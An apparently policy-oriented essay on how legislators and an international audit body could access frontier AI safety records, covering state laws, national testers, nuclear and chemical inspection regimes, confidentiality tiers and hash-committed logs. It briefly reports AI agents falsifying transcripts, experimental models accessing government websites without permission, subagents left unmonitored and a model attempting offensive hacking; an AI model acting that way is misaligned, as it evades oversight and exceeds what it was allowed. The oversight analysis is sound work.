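Under amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services oversees the state's RAISE Act, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the first version would have let the Attorney General read developers' safety protocols without redactions. In the final version, which follows California's law more closely, the new office receives developers'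 reports instead.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to submit summaries of their internal-use assessments. As in California, journalists cannot obtain either through a public-records request. But the office may send both to "other governmental entities", whereas California's clause does not cover the internal-use summaries.

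It isn't clear whether the legislature counts as such an entity. The section mentions legislators only as recipients of an annual report, starting in 2028, that contains anonymised information on incidents. The report goes to the governor and to eight party leaders and senior committee members from both parties, so the majority cannot keep it to itself.

New York is better prepared than California for possible federal rules. A developer that reports incidents under an equivalent federal standard must send copies to the New York office at the same time. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026), the office can also consider requiring developers to publish more, including information that emerges after an incident. A future head of the office could therefore make the regime more open without a new statute.

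### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), no other US law requires this. Both parties supported the idea, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a 110 to 0 vote in the state's House of Representatives.

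The auditor may read everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. In return, the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying and impose confidentiality. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor depends on the developer's goodwill, much as private evaluators do.

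The audit report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the audit method and the kind of information reviewed. It must also name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest, which is more than the European Commission does for its own staff. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the Act and the developer's own framework, so a developer that follows a weak framework could pass.

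Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions", along with a short summary of the findings. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted report. If they ask for access, the developer may still redact the report. The auditor, a private firm paid by the developer, can therefore read material that the officials who enforce the law have no stated right to see. The Act gives the auditor no right to contest a redaction or to tell readers how it affects the conclusions, as Apollo Research may do under its contract with OpenAI.

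Officials may sometimes get the full report anyway. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently thought the state might receive some. The developer must also keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The Attorney General could presumably ask a court for that copy in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, and that reason might be in the redacted part.

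State legislators can read the redacted report like anyone else. The Attorney General or the agency may also send them incident reports, and from 2029 they will receive an annual report with anonymised information on incidents. These limits are partly a result of lobbying. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments clarified how auditors should protect proprietary information, after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns.

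### The British and American testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers and decides what to publish. In May 2024 it reported results for five models under colour code names, so readers could not tell which company had done badly. But later that year it named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in joint reports with its American counterpart. The institute keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and it leaves out proprietary information and anything related to national security.

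Because the institute has no statute of its own, no law specifies which results it must publish or send to Parliament. Journalists can make freedom-of-information requests, but British law has exemptions for information that a company gave in confidence and for commercial interests. A parliamentary committee can question the responsible minister, but this is easier if the committee knows which evaluation to ask about.

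The US government's tester, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The same month, the Commerce Department removed a description of the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, Trump administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

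President Trump had signed the order on 2 June. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), it moves the evaluation of models towards a classified framework run by national-security agencies. Companies would still submit models for review, but most of the results would stay secret. The Standing is an obscure website and a weak source for so large a change, but its account is consistent with the halt in publication, which had lasted into November according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

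Congress's questions about the halt began on 30 June, earlier than the August date given by the Associated Press. That day Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, arguing in a letter released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) that more published research would help American developers compete. In early August a group of Democratic senators asked how the administration decides when to limit access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). This format is sensible because it makes officials separate secret information from information that is merely embarrassing.

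On 13 August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why the administration had blocked the centre's reports, removed two of its leaders and taken down the documents on testing agreements. He also complained that the centre refused to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI. But his letter cites a preliminary evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, by the American and British institutes. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Either the halt had exceptions or the British institute published the evaluation.

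In November two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent director. The arrangement could also make it harder for Congress to get testimony, since White House advisers often decline to testify, while Commerce Department officials routinely agree.

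### Australia's proposed audits

In October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended independent safety audits of leading AI companies, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relies on ABC News. Its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, wrote to the prime minister that experts should have access to companies' systems and be required to report risks and incidents to the government. The committee also wanted developers that train frontier models in Australia to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to new models. It planned to deliver its final report at the end of November.

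The committee made these recommendations after OpenAI's experimental models accessed Australian government websites without permission during training. OpenAI took several months to identify the problem and tell the government. The committee's proposal would require auditors to report incidents they found directly to the government. Neither the Illinois law nor the contracts between companies and private evaluators generally require this. But UA.News mentions no duty to inform Parliament, even though a parliamentary committee made the proposal.

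### What an international body would inherit

| Regime | What the developer hands over | Who reads it | What the public gets | What legislators may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and model access on request; model reports from Code signatories | The Commission and experts it appoints | Summaries in some cases; documents on request, with broad exceptions | Answers to questions; documents under the public-access rules |
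| California, SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks | Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Incident and employee reports at officials' discretion; anonymised annual reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; other government bodies at its discretion | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | An anonymised annual report for eight named office-holders; access to other reports is unclear |
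| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027; audits from 2028) | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks; full records to the auditor | The auditor; officials have a right only to a redacted audit report | The redacted audit report and a summary of it | The public version; incident reports at officials' discretion; an anonymised annual report |
| UK AI Security Institute | Model access under voluntary agreements | Institute staff | Results that the institute chooses to publish | Answers from ministers; no statutory right to results |
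| US CAISSI | Models for voluntary review | CAISSI; national-security agencies, according to The Standing | Very little since June 2026 | Whatever the administration provides, possibly in a classified annex |
| Australia (proposed) | Access to company systems | Independent auditors, who report to the government | Not specified in press reports | Not specified in press reports |

An international audit body could borrow some definitions from the three states, which use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident. Developers therefore already have to sort events into categories that would work across borders. But the audit body would need a broader definition of an incident to learn about near misses and attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

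The states' record-keeping rules could help even more. New York and Illinois, like California, require developers to keep unredacted documents for five years. New York's version is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026). If a treaty gave the audit body a right to inspect these documents, its staff could compare them with the public versions and judge whether the developer's reasons for each redaction were honest.

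The audit body would find it harder to get the reports that officials already hold. *Article 78* lets the Commission and EU member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. An international organisation is not another country's regulator, so the EU might have to change the rule or sign a separate agreement. California and Illinois each list their own legislature, governor and state agencies, along with the federal government, as possible recipients of incident reports. The audit body would probably have to ask the federal government for any reports the states had passed on, and the current administration opposes global governance of AI.

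The phrase "other governmental entities" in New York's law might, read generously, include an international organisation. The New York State Senate's text keeps reports exempt from the state's public-records law even after the office shares them. If New York demanded similar protection from the audit body, the auditors could read an incident report but might need the state's permission to tell a parliament elsewhere what was in it.

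## What gives an international body the right to enter and to ask?

The AI laws of 2026 give rights of access to national or state officials. For an international audit body to gain such rights, states would first have to sign a treaty promising one another that auditors could see certain sites and records. A treaty doesn't normally bind a private company, so each host state would then need a law requiring its developers to give auditors that access. An auditor at a developer's office would rely on that law and on the host state's willingness to enforce it.

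The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements with states. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for agreements with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The state accepts inspections and must take whatever steps the inspectors need to do their job. The company that runs the reactor is not a party to the agreement. If the company refused them entry, the inspectors would complain to the state, and then to the agency's Board of Governors, which can report the matter to the UN Security Council.

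### Three designs

A treaty inspectorate would employ its own auditors and send them to developers. It would hold test results, incident logs, security reviews and interview notes, or at least its staff's notes on these records. It would have more information than a body of any other design, so a spy would gain more from its files. The IAEA is the usual model, though it depends on states more than the comparison suggests. Each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, which the agency checks with independent measurements.

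A certifying body would audit national regulators, which would oversee the companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as "jurisdictional certification", drawing partly on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization examines whether a country supervises its airlines properly, but does not inspect the airlines itself. An AI equivalent would hold copies of national laws, regulators' budgets and procedures, and perhaps a sample of their case files. Developers' secrets would mostly stay in their home countries, which should make the design easier for host states to accept. But the audit could miss a regulator that kept its records in order while treating a national champion leniently.

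Certification also needs a penalty for states that fail it. Trager and colleagues suggested that other countries refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting only states with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. That threat would work on most countries but much less well on the United States, because the scheme builds on American export controls.

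A network of national institutes would need the least new law. Each institute would test models under its own country's rules and share results with the others. A central office would hold common methods and whatever summaries the members chose to send. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Sharing methods is fairly easy, and Britain promised in April 2026 to publish its best practice for other institutes (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Results are harder to share, because an institute can pass on only what its government and its agreements with developers allow. Those agreements may also be weak. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that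 the American institute first got access to the two companies' models through memoranda with no legal force.

### What nuclear inspectors may ask for

The IAEA's information rights begin with declarations. A state first reports all the nuclear material its agreement covers, then any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. The state keeps the underlying records for at least five years, the same period as in the American state laws on AI.

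The state also supplies design information, such as a plant's layout and how material moves through it. If the state considers a design especially sensitive, the inspectors must be prepared to read it on the state's premises, and the agency need not receive a copy. An audit body could accept the same arrangement for training code.

The International Atomic Energy Agency may demand only the minimum information it needs. This limit works for nuclear material because inspectors know in advance which measurements they want, but an AI auditor often won't know whether a document matters until she has read it.

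Routine inspections cover the records and certain "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on beforehand. If the agency thinks the state's information is inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, with access to further places or documents, but it must first consult the state and normally needs its agreement. The state can also object to individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany those it accepts. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. An AI auditor under such a rule would have to ask the developer's employees to run each test, and would need some way to confirm that they had run it on the right model.

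These rights were too narrow to uncover a secret programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 the world learned how far Iraq had gone towards a bomb, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their original agreements. States that do so must declare much more, including some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to look for undeclared material or activities, or to settle a question about a declaration. They can ask to take environmental samples at any location they specify, with at least 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. But they may not systematically verify every item in a state's declarations.

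### Challenge inspections

Chemical inspectors have a stronger right on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can request an inspection of any place in another member state. The convention's Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and neither state may vote. The accused state therefore needs broad support on the Council to avoid an inspection, whereas under the IAEA's template it can withhold its agreement at the outset.

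| Right | Where inspectors may go | Notice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection (nuclear) | Agreed points in declared facilities, and their records | 24 hours or a week; some visits unannounced | A maximum amount of inspection per year |
| Special inspection (nuclear) | Further places or information | As soon as possible after consultation | The state must agree, unless the board or a tribunal overrules it |
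| Complementary access (nuclear) | Declared sites and research locations; other places for sampling | 24 hours; usually two hours for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting | The state may shield secrets and, for some locations, offer other evidence |
| Challenge inspection (chemical) | Any place in a member state | 12 hours before the team reaches the country | The state may take another 108 hours to open the site |

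A challenge procedure modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would be attractive for frontier AI because China could request an inspection of an American data centre, or the United States of a Chinese one, without either having to admit the other's officials as inspectors. The convention bars nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state from the inspection team.

But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty years. In April 2018, a coalition led by the United States launched airstrikes on Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead. One deterrent may be that the accuser must supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its spies. It may also expect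 the accused state to request an inspection in return. States would have the same worries about AI, so an audit body that could enter only after an accusation might rarely enter.

### Managed access in a data centre

Both regimes allow managed access, in which the inspected state may protect information unrelated to the inspection but must still show that it is complying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of relevant chemicals. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is not part of a violation, for example by partly lifting a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

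Suppose a treaty required developers to declare large training runs, and inspectors suspected that a data centre in Texas was hiding one. The data centre also processes hospital records and runs software for the US military. If the audit body copied the rules for chemical inspections word for word, the operator could log off the computers that the inspectors had come to examine. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still learn a good deal without the computers, because they can take samples, but at a data centre the computers hold most of the evidence.

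Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on the operator's duty to offer other evidence. The operator could refuse to show the hospital's data but let inspectors pick a number of server racks at random and read their power and network records. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and in constant communication, so these records would probably distinguish it from ordinary work. Belfield describes another proposal, in which auditors send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that is supposed to be idle answers late, it may be working on something undeclared, and the auditor can detect this without seeing the data on the chip.

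The timetable would also need to change. Under the chemical rules, up to five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry to the site. In the meantime, the inspected state and the inspectors record vehicles leaving and may search some of them, though not people or their private cars. These checks suit drums of chemicals, but an AI operator could delete its logs in minutes and send a copy of a model abroad electronically. An audit body would need a duty to preserve records from the moment of notice, and preferably a continuous log that the operator could not alter.

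Managed access is harder still to apply to a developer's documents and staff. If a company claims that a memo concerns only an unrelated product, an inspector can't verify the claim without reading the memo. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive part of a site. A similar rule in an AI treaty might help by letting one auditor read the memo and tell her colleagues whether it is relevant.

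### How host states limit access

The United States and China, which have most of the frontier AI developers, have unusually light obligations in the nuclear regime. Both are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only its other members to accept IAEA inspections. The United States has voluntarily opened its civil nuclear sites to inspection since the treaty's early years. According to the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the United States wanted to show countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. But it kept a national-security exclusion, which it can use at its "sole discretion", and it can leave sensitive locations out of its declarations. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would place the strictest obligations on countries that have no frontier developers.

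American law adds further conditions. The U.S. Code's *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access* forbids complementary access without the US government's authorisation. The U.S. Code's *Title 22, §8122* requires written notice and bars inspectors from pricing, personnel and research records unless the protocol requires access to them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the American official who leads the host team decides whether each IAEA request is consistent with the protocol. Similar exclusions would ruin an AI audit, since an auditor would need research and personnel records to find out what a developer knew and who decided to go ahead.

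The US law on chemical inspections contains an even broader veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the president may refuse an inspection if he decides that it may threaten national-security interests. The convention itself lets a state protect national security during an inspection but forbids it to use this right to conceal a violation. If the owner of a US site withholds consent, officials need a warrant. For a challenge inspection they would have to show a judge probable cause, and the suspicions of a rival government might not be enough. The warrant requirement comes from the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, so a treaty could not simply remove it. An audit body could avoid many such disputes if the host state made consent to audits a condition of a developer's licence.

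For more than a decade, China refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of audit firms, freely inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. The PCAOB must inspect any firm, including a foreign one, that audits a company listed on an American stock exchange. In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which threatened to stop American trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. Its inspectors went to Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had finally had full access.

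The dispute shows that a host state may give up a secrecy claim when refusal has serious consequences. China had maintained for years that audit papers could contain state secrets, but its companies also wanted American investors. An AI audit body would need members with something comparable to withhold, such as access to a large market. The European Union might have that leverage, but most signatories of the September appeal probably do not on their own. The PCAOB was also a national regulator backed by the world's largest capital market, so its success is weaker evidence of what an international organisation could achieve.

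An informal arrangement gave Britain little protection against losing access to new AI models. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from other governments' testers until American officials considered them secure. Anthropic did not give the British institute its latest Mythos model and offered no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Accounts differ on how firm the instruction was. NDTV Profit describes a requirement for White House approval, while LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Washington "asked" the companies. Either way, the companies could not have cited a treaty or British law as grounds for refusing.

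The administration reversed its position in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Under a treaty, Washington could still have imposed a block, but it would have had to invoke an exception, and Britain would have had a forum in which to complain.

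A paper from the University of Surrey advises countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. For an audit body, such a guarantee would have to cover its staff by name or role, whatever their nationality. Otherwise, orders like the one against Anthropic in June could apply to them. That order applied even to the company's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

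### Kilograms and capabilities

Even with perfect access, an AI auditor would be unable to measure the thing it is worried about, as nuclear inspectors can. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. If inspectors find 89.6 kilograms instead of the expected 90, they report 0.4 kilograms of "material unaccounted for", along with the margin of error. The International Atomic Energy Agency also converts different materials into a common unit, the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one, and 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% count as four. A facility with five effective kilograms or fewer gets at most one routine inspection a year.

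The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. Belfield finds the nuclear comparison appealing because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while the dual-use goods on the nuclear control lists each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers could train frontier models with fewer chips or spread the work over many sites.

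An auditor needs to know what a model can do, but computing power measures only how much computation went into training it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that proposals for international agreements set their thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, well under the 10^25 at which the EU presumes a systemic risk.

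Evaluations test capabilities more directly, but they don't supply the missing unit. Scholefield and colleagues explain that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. The British institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Models can also be copied perfectly, so a developer whose model has been stolen still has it, and an inspector would find no shortfall like the one left by stolen plutonium.

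An audit body could therefore use nuclear inspection methods to count chips and large training runs. To judge models, it would need broader rights than the IAEA has, including access to documents and staff, because no single measurement would be enough.

### Access in the draft AI agreements

The most demanding published draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would have states ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, supported by challenge inspections, whistleblowers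 and the members' intelligence agencies. The United States and China would lead the governing council and could also check each other independently. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of models, information security and governance above a threshold of computing power. A network of national institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Today's institutes lack that power, and a host state would have to let its own institute, or perhaps a foreign one, stop a leading company's work.

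Belfield would build up to intrusive access over many years. The international agency he proposes would start with shared evaluations and a stronger network of institutes, then develop common safeguards and monitor compliance with them. Trial audits and inspections of data centres would come last. This order is politically realistic, since states could gain some confidence in the agency before letting its inspectors in. But in its early years the agency would depend on the evidence that institutes and developers chose to share, and would have few ways to find out what they had left out.

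## Which audit records need to be secret?

An audit body with good access would soon hold thousands of records, from test scores to notes of conversations with engineers. A stolen model does very different damage from an embarrassing email, so sensible confidentiality rules would depend on what someone could do with each record, who might do it, and when the danger would pass, even though developers may want to call every record confidential.

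### Harms that justify secrecy, and harms that don't

Model weights need the strictest protection, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. The audit body does not need to hold them, since its staff can test the model on the developer's machines. Training methods also deserve protection for years, because a rival could use them for that long, though a small part of a method may reveal little. The environments in which a model practises tasks during training are sensitive mainly in bulk, according to Charnock and colleagues, so auditors could examine a random sample at little risk to the developer.

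Details of a security flaw usually need to stay secret only until a fix has reached the people who need it. When Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* described the software vulnerabilities that the company's Mythos Preview model had found, over 99% of them were still unpatched, so the company withheld the details. METR publicly described a bug that had left Anthropic's subagents (helpers to which an AI agent hands parts of a task) unmonitored, but only after Anthropic had fixed it.

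Instructions for dangerous uses, such as a working method for growing a pathogen, remain dangerous even after the developer has stopped its model from repeating them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that in biosecurity even the test questions and answer keys may be unfit for wide publication.

A test score helps an attacker much less. Several leading developers and government institutes regularly publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned, however, that a rival that saw results before a launch might learn it was falling behind and neglect safety to catch up. That is a reason to keep a score from competitors until the model's release, and perhaps a little longer, but not for years.

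Secrecy can protect the privacy of users whose conversations appear in logs and of employees who talk to auditors. Auditors can often remove names without weakening a finding, but in a team of four, a job title may still identify an employee who spoke to them.

State secrets are harder for outsiders to judge, because the host state will want to decide for itself what counts as one. The host state should at least have to name the category of secret, set a review date and let the audit body say publicly that something has been withheld.

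Legal liability is a weaker reason for keeping audit records secret. If developers fear that courts will demand whatever they have shared with auditors, their staff may write less down, which would hurt future audits. But secrecy could deprive people harmed by a model of the evidence they need to sue. A treaty could address both concerns by preventing courts from demanding the audit body's copies while still letting them demand the originals from the developer.

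Embarrassment alone does not justify secrecy. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that documents about a company's structure and governance carry little security risk, although publishing them could hurt its reputation, and calls them the clearest case for unrestricted access by auditors. The public need not see every such document, but if one shows that managers ignored a warning, that finding should not be left out to spare the developer embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues expect that a company may also want to omit near misses from a summary because nobody was hurt.

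### Levels, audiences and expiry dates

Under graduated disclosure, different audiences get different amounts of information, or get it at different times. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary that the auditor had attested was fair. This works well enough for a private auditor in one country, but an international body would have to consider that some of its member governments spy on one another.

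An audit body should adopt rules from two proposals for scientific publishing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure. At the most restrictive level, researchers register at once that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a confidential panel for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The panel would check whether withheld material is sensitive and could move it to a more open tier. The proposal would also bar researchers from basing a conclusion such as "below threshold" on evidence in the most restricted tier. Without such rules, a developer could prevent anyone from checking its strongest claims by marking the evidence secret.

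Suppose the audit body has examined Calder, a fictional developer that is about to release a model. The body assigns each audit record one of four access levels. Anyone may read a *public* record. Member governments and cleared committees (small parliamentary groups authorised to read secret material) may read a *shared* record. A *restricted* record is for the audit team, Calder and the host-state officials who may have to act on it. Only named individuals may read a *sealed* record.

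| Record | Level and audience | Expiry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a hacking test: 31 of 40 tasks solved | Restricted | Release of the model, or six months if Calder only uses it internally | Rivals could learn how strong the model is, but the score teaches nobody to hack |
| Questions and answers from a biology test | Sealed: the test's designers and two auditors, but not Calder | None; review every two years | The content is dangerous, and Calder could train the model on the answers |
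| Prompt that elicited advice on growing a pathogen, with the model's reply | Restricted | Prompt: 90 days after auditors confirm the fix, if it fails on other developers' models too. Reply: none; review every two years | A repair makes the prompt useless but leaves the advice dangerous |
| Interview in which an engineer says monitoring was off for two nights | Sealed: the two interviewers | Substance: publication of the audit report, if other evidence confirms it. Name: only with her consent | Her managers could retaliate |
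| Incident log for those two nights | Restricted; a summary is shared | One year, after removal of users' data | The log reveals how the monitoring works and contains private conversations |
| Board minute approving the release despite the gap | Restricted, for reading at Calder's offices; the decision is shared | Decision: publication of the audit report. Legal advice: the end of any lawsuit | Legislators need to know who accepted the risk, but Calder may consult its lawyers in private |
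| Description of a hole in the sandbox | Restricted, plus other developers that use the same software | 30 days after all of them install the repair | Attackers could use it until then |
| Reward settings from the model's training | Sealed: two auditors, at Calder's offices | Three years, renewable once | A rival could copy them |
| Record of a military customer's use of the model | Sealed: one auditor cleared by the host state | Five years, renewable with written reasons | It could reveal military plans |
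| Email telling staff to skip a safety test before the launch | Shared, then public without junior employees' names | Publication of the audit report | It would only embarrass Calder |

The length of each secrecy period is debatable, but it matters more that each restriction ends unless somebody gives a reason to renew it. If records stayed secret until somebody asked for their release, most would stay secret indefinitely, because outsiders rarely know what to ask for.

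Parts of several records need different treatment. The public can learn that a prompt got past the model's safeguards, how serious the problem was and when Calder fixed it, years before anyone publishes the model's reply. The engineer's interview led the auditors to the log, and the published report can cite the log alone. The auditors should still check whether the report and the log together reveal that she was the source. If only three people knew that monitoring was off, even a carefully worded finding could identify her.

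The score on the hacking test can stay secret only for a limited time, even if Calder never releases the model. Otherwise, a developer could hide its most capable systems from the public by keeping them for its own use. Transluce accepted a restriction of this kind at OpenAI.

### Reading on site and publishing summaries

The simplest way to check a secret record is to read it where it is kept, without removing it. Evaluators did this at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and companies do something similar before a merger. The prospective buyer's staff study sensitive files in a "clean room", and a "clean team" reads what the people who set prices must not see. Auditors could also divide the material so that no one person sees all of it. This method can be used now and suits training code and board minutes particularly well.

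Charnock and colleagues warn that an audit loses independence if the developer has too much control over the auditors' notes and records. They mention escrow as one option, in which a third party holds the notes. An international body could keep the notes in a sealed room in the host state and control the lock itself, so that a later reviewer could see how its staff reached their conclusions.

Summary statistics are also ready to use and inexpensive to produce. Calder could report how many alarms its monitors raised in a month and how many its staff investigated, without showing any conversations. But a summary is less reliable when its coverage is incomplete, as OpenAI's figure for its own monitoring showed. Auditors should therefore choose the statistic themselves, draw their own sample of the underlying records and state what the count excludes.

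An AI system could also read a memo that no foreign auditor may see and report only whether the memo concerns the audit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought this would be very useful if both sides could trust the system, but said it needed favourable developments in AI. AI agents have since become far more capable, but METR and Redwood found at OpenAI that they are hard to trust.

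### How a hash protects a log

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer lock in the contents of a record without showing it to anyone. The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added, the hash begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to make a different file with the same hash.

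Calder's incident log could go through these steps:

1. Calder exports the log as a file while an auditor watches, and adds a long random number to it. Without that number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short log and test each guess against the hash.
2. Calder and the auditor each calculate the file's hash and check that they agree.
3. The audit body publishes the hash and the date in a ledger. Several member states keep copies, so the audit body can't quietly change an entry.
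4. Calder keeps the file. The audit body doesn't need a copy.
5. Two years later, a court or parliamentary inquiry obtains the file from Calder and calculates its hash again.
6. If the result matches the ledger, the file is identical to the one that Calder exported. If it doesn't, somebody has altered the file or Calder has handed over the wrong one.

Calder could also hash each entry separately with its own random number, then publish one hash of the resulting list. An inquiry could later check the entries for one night without reading the rest of the month's.

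The technique is mature and costs almost nothing. Anthropic already publishes a ledger of hashes for security findings that it has reported or plans to report, so that readers can check the details it publishes later. For audits, the main difficulty is making developers file hashes early enough. If Calder edits the log before step 1, the hash will match the edited version. A hash filed after the Hugging Face attack would not have shown that agents had already falsified transcripts. A hash also can't restore a log that Calder has deleted, though it would make it hard for Calder to deny that the log had existed.

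### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

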